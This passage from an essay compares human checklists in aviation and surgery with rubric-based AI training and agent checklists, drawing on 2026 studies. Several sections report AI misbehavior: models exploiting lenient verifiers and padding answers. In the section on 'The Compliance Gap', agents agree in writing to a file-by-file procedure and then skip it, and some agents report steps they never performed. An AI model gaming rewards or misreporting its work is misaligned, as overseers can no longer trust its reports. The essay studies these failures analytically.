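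These methods are hard to rank against the other remedies because each research group uses its own models, verifiers and judges. In one of the few direct comparisons, Ryu and colleagues tested a method that adds criteria at every training step, based on how the current model's answers differ from the original's. That method still rewards only the criteria that an answer meets. FORK did better than such rewards on the combined measure of precision and recall, scoring 38.6% against 28.8% on medical questions, but it had an advantage because it trains on a version of that measure.

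## Which lessons carry over to AI feedback

Some failures of rubric training look familiar from hospitals and cockpits. Verifiers credited requirements that the answers did not meet, and models got worse at things that no criterion covered. It is tempting to conclude that the long record of human checklists predicts how AI feedback will behave. That conclusion depends on an argument from analogy:

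- Checklists help under certain conditions and fail without them.
- Feedback from a rubric resembles a checklist in the ways that matter.
- Rubric feedback will therefore succeed and fail in similar places.

### Weak points in the argument

The first premise is better supported for completing steps than for improving results. Birth attendants in BetterBirth carried out far more of the listed practices, but their patients did no better. The analogy suggests that a rubric will make a model meet more of the listed criteria but may not improve its answers. The evidence for the conditions themselves (a known right action, a skilled user, a fixed moment and enough time) comes mostly from observation and accident reports, not from experiments that varied them.

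Checklists and AI feedback rubrics have the same form. In both cases, somebody decides beforehand what matters, writes it down as separate items, and judges the whole by the items marked as done. But a checklist mostly helps people who already know the steps, by reminding them of one they forgot, whereas a rubric score works by changing what the model tends to write.

Even if both premises hold, similar failures can have different causes and need different remedies. A nurse may tick a box falsely to avoid a manager's questions, while a verifier may accept a vague sentence because it matches the topic. Both records are too favorable, but relaxing the pressure to report would help only the hospital. Matching failures are also easy to find after the fact because both fields have many. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target, predicts padded answers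 without evidence from aviation.

The analogy with aviation and surgery adds little evidence about rubric training, because researchers can study rubric training directly. The analogy is more useful for suggesting ideas to test, and which ideas apply depends on what the checklist is for.

### Three uses of a list

| Use | When the list takes effect | Human example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
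| Reminder | During the task | A crew reads the before-takeoff checklist | An agent works with a checklist in its instructions |
| Audit | After the task | Ontario's hospitals report completed checklists | A benchmark grades answers against physicians' criteria |
| Score that reshapes the performer | Between one attempt and the next | None is close | Rubric training |

Nearly all the evidence from cockpits concerns checklists used as reminders, so it applies best to AI systems that read a list while they work. Hospital compliance reporting is an audit, but Ontario's public reporting also gave staff a reason to tick boxes, which makes it the closest human equivalent to a score used to train AI.

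A verifier that is good enough for an audit can be too weak for training. If it wrongly accepts one item in ten, and these errors fall equally on good and bad answers, they barely affect a comparison of two models. In training, however, answers that trigger an error earn a higher reward and become more common, so the errors accumulate.

### Agents with a checklist in front of them

The closest AI counterpart to a pilot with a checklist is an agent, a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. Agents make errors that resemble lapses. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ran each of 12 models three times through 73 simulated emergencies in two types of light aircraft. The models read gauges and set switches, without a handbook or checklist. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol (since superseded), finished 72.6% of its runs completely and safely.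 In two thirds of all failed runs, the model achieved the critical outcomes but omitted some other required step. For 10 of the 12 models, more than half of the omitted steps were ones the model performed in another run of the same emergency.

This is close to forgetting a familiar step, though a model's output is partly random, and it may have got the step right by luck the other time. Yuan and colleagues also examined the failed runs of four models whose reasoning they could read. The weakest model failed 526 items without giving a reason, and the strongest had 114 such failures. Failures with a stated reason stayed between 117 and 164 for all four. In one of these, a model restoring electrical power left the standby battery off because it associated the battery with the fire procedure. If the pattern holds, better models will need reminders less and correct plans more. An emergency checklist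 can supply both, but the benchmark did not test models with one.

AI agents still skip steps when they have a written procedure. *MANTRA* (2026) ran six models on 285 tasks governed by written manuals, and none complied very closely. Of the 10,895 failed checks, 76% failed because the agent left out an action.

Developers often supply procedures as "skills", folders of instructions that an agent opens when it needs them. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) found that 33% of the published skills it studied included instructions for the agent to verify its output, often with a checklist or rubric. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 528 matched sets of runs. Agents succeeded in 61.9% of runs with a skill, 59.1% with no help, and 55.9% with notes taken directly from earlier attempts. An AI judge attributed 65.7% of the skills' effects to giving the agent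 a usable order of steps, and 4.5% to supplying knowledge it lacked.

Skills reduced software setup failures from 5.3% of runs to 0.2%, but errors in the solution's logic only from 8.3% to 7.4%, which fits the division between lapses and mistakes. In 10% of runs with a skill, the agent ignored or misapplied it, sometimes by following it after its assumptions had stopped holding, a failure Dekker also described in people.

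*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) reports the most direct test of a checklist. The researchers simulated a purchasing project in which a user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one, and mentioned finished steps again without wanting them repeated. A run succeeded only if the agent did every requested step exactly once and nothing else. All the agents could see the conversation so far. Some also had an accurate checklist of what was done, blocked or cancelled. Others received a direct instruction at each turn, such as "already done", and a final group had software that also refused wrong actions.

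| Help given, 10-step project | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B, reasoning before each reply | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| Accurate checklist | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| Instruction at each turn | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| Instruction, with wrong actions blocked | 98% | 95% | 98% |

The checklist was always correct, but it helped less than one might expect. In one run the model acknowledged that the checklist marked a step as done, then did the step again. When the larger model reasoned before each reply, the checklist made no difference on the 10-step project but raised success from 63% to 88% on a 15-step project with more dependencies. Capable models may benefit from a checklist mainly on difficult projects.

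Agents that kept their own record did better than agents that received the accurate checklist (70% against 55%), although nobody checked the record. Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing down the state of a task influences behavior more than reading it. Pilots also have to state the setting themselves, answering "15" when a colleague calls "flaps", but the colleague listens to the answer.

Software that blocks wrong actions helps only if it identifies them correctly. When researchers added about two errors per project to its record of finished steps, success fell from 98% to 41%. On another test, agents had to judge from ordinary text whether a task was due. The larger model did best when it only saw the record. With the smaller model, blocking software refused about 22 actions per run, but 17 of those actions were correct, and the agent succeeded less often than it did with no help.

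These experiments used simulated users, and the main grid used two open models. They also tested lists that tracked progress, which are more like an electronic checklist than a paper card.

### Agents that agree to a procedure and skip it

*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) compares AI agents with pilots and surgeons. In the main experiment, agents were supposed to check 50 files by opening each one individually, but they also had a tool that processed files in a batch. Under the plainest wording, "check these files", six models used the batch tool in all 60 runs. In each of its ten runs, one of them, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed in writing to the procedure but skipped it.

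The models could follow the procedure. When the prompt told them not to read in batches, four of the six opened 90% to 100% of the files individually. A single correction fixed all 30 runs in which Shin tried it. Agents followed 97% of instructions to record a reason for each decision, but only 4% of instructions to mask personal data before analyzing it, even though that task offered no batch tool. Shin suggests that training rewards text that people like, and people can see a written reason but not the order of the steps behind an answer. This is plausible, but the experiments did not test it by varying how the six models were rewarded.

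The paper's broader claims need more caution. It has a single author, and most conditions had only five to ten runs per model. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the 0% figure may not describe current agents.

Shin also offers two theorems, one of which holds that the gap between a model's words and actions is inevitable when the reward depends only on text. Such a reward cannot distinguish a model that followed the procedure from one that only wrote that it did, so it gives no incentive either to follow the procedure or to skip it. For the gap to be inevitable, something else must favor skipping it, such as the smaller number of steps, and the proof assumes this instead of deriving it.

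According to the other theorem, nobody can detect the gap from text alone. This is nearly true by definition, because Shin defines the gap as the part of the agent's behavior that the text does not predict. The proof also assumes that this part is statistically independent of the text. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the agent opened the files individually, that holds only if the text settles the question completely or compliance is equally likely whatever the agent writes. Shin is interested in the second case, where the assumption already implies that the text cannot reveal whether the agent complied.

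In the accompanying experiment, nine people read only the agents' text, and their majority vote did not identify any of 15 compliant runs as compliant. AI judges were right 40% to 53% of the time on average, compared with about 33% for guessing among three categories, so the text did contain some information. A program that read the log of the agents' actions was right at least 95% of the time.

Aviation is a good comparison. An action log can show whether an agent really did a check, just as the cockpit recording from Delta 1141 showed that the reply about the flaps came too fast for a real check. Surgery is a weaker comparison. Shin credits the WHO checklist with making verbal confirmations observable, but in Belgium, video showed that the completed checklists were unreliable. Shin also compares the AI result with the 96.5-point gap at Brown's Australian hospital. Comparing the sizes of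 the two figures tells us little, because the AI figure comes from the wording that produced the least compliance and Brown's probably comes from a strict definition.

### How closely the failures match

Hollow completion has two counterparts in AI. The first is a lenient verifier in rubric training. The weak verifier that Mahmoud and colleagues used wrongly accepted 19.8% of science criteria and wrongly rejected only 4.4%, so its errors, like the ticks on the Belgian checklists, made performance look better than it was. The match is partial, because the verifier is not judging its own work and gains nothing from a favorable record. The second is an agent that reports a step it never performed, which is a closer match because the same party acts and reports. Yuan and colleagues saw such false reports in the simulated cockpit, and Shin saw them with the files.

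Unforeseen emergencies closely resemble AI failures that no criterion names, because both are gaps in coverage. The causes differ, though. The checklists didn't cover the damage to Qantas 32 because it was so unlikely, whereas rubrics give little weight to false claims and padding even though these are among the most common faults in AI answers. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even in the physicians' criteria on HealthBench, 76.1% of the weight rewards including something and 22.5% concerns errors or unwanted content. The consequences also differ, because a crew can use its judgment when a checklist doesn't cover a problem, while training can push a model toward the failures its rubric misses.

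Rubrics full of minor criteria resemble overlong checklists only loosely. Pilots cut corners on long lists, but a verifier checks every item, so the harm comes from how the item scores add up. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that 13.5% of the criteria in the rubrics it examined were critical, while 11.3% were duplicates and 7.2% concerned formatting. Unless the weights correct for this, an answer can get more points from duplicate and formatting criteria than from critical ones.

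The parallel is closer for agents that have to read the list themselves. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested agents with and without skills. Skills raised scores by 19.0 percentage points on tasks with two or three skills, by 10.1 on tasks with four or more, and by 0.7 on the five tasks with the longest documents. Those tasks may have differed in other ways, and *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, 2026), an audit of the benchmark, found flaws in some of its grading. The audit found no task on which skills did statistically significant harm. Long instructions probably help less than short ones, but the evidence does not show that they hurt.

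Checklist items can also conflict. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), GPT-5-mini received eight instructions at once, and obeying one about output format made it silently violate four others. The crew of Qantas 32 similarly received conflicting fuel messages.

The main lesson of Swissair 111 is that quick protective steps should come before a long search. This doesn't apply to an ordinary rubric score, because the score is a sum and the order of the items doesn't change it. The lesson may apply to agents with a limited number of steps, but none of these studies tested that.

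### Where people and models differ

A model does not get tired, and a verifier can grade its ten-thousandth answer as carefully as its first. This removes one cause of skipped items, but models still skip them. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reports that models follow instructions less well as the number of instructions, the length of the input and the length of the conversation increase. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested 20 models with 10 to 500 rules, and the strongest models held steady up to a point and then declined sharply. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), compliance weakened as agents wrote more functions in a session. But when an agent omitted something, it typically did so by about the fourth function, which is too early to resemble fatigue.

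AI developers can write a new checklist for every request and leave out items that don't apply. The WHO surgical checklist is fixed, so it includes blood loss even for a routine hernia repair. *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (Mascagni, Sharan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a set of static prompts that does not work at the level of the single patient. But nobody tests most of the lists written for a single request. Gawande expected the first draft of any checklist to fail in use, and a rubric that a model writes for one question is usually never revised.

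Model training also applies far more pressure than any mandate. Mahmoud's medical run went through about 12,500 questions five times and compared a new group of answers each time, so verifier errors could affect the model in more than 60,000 rounds. An Ontario nurse had to satisfy a manager, but was also guided by professional training, colleagues and the patient on the table. During rubric training, the score is usually the only thing that determines which answers become more likely.

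Finally, the trained model usually does not see the rubric when it answers, so it cannot tick an item it hasn't done, as a nurse can. Instead, training on scores teaches it habits that earn points across many rubrics, such as adding a stock safety disclaimer. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) is one exception. It uses the rubric both to reward the model and to help it revise its answers, so the rubric is a reminder as well as a score.

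### Suggestions for design

The following suggestions are inferences from both bodies of evidence, not findings, and developers should test them before relying on them.

Software should block out-of-order steps, not just display a list, when it can verify with certainty whether a step is finished. If that decision depends on interpreting text, displaying the list is safer. An agent could also keep its own record while software checks each entry against the action log. Zhang and colleagues tested a self-kept record, but only without such checks.

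Developers could test verifiers by planting errors, as two German surgeons did to test their colleagues. *MetaRubric* does a version of this by removing the required evidence from an answer and checking whether the criterion still earns credit. It would make sense to repeat the test during training, because the weak verifier gave false credit more often as training went on.

Each criterion should contain one requirement, since criteria with several parts were a common source of false credits. The Ontario record had the same defect because it used three boxes for a whole checklist.

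Boeing's rule of leaving out steps that pilots never forget should not carry over to training. Pilots don't forget a step because it is left off the list, but a model can lose a good habit that its reward doesn't measure, as the fall in factual correctness suggests. So although a list that an agent reads should be short, a list used to train a model also has to cover what the model already does well.

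No rubric will cover everything, so developers also need a measure of quality that does not depend on it. Michigan's intensive care units, for example, counted infections rather than ticked boxes. One option is to have judges compare answers without the rubric. Their judgments should not be part of the training reward, because a model can learn to exploit the judges' preferences too.
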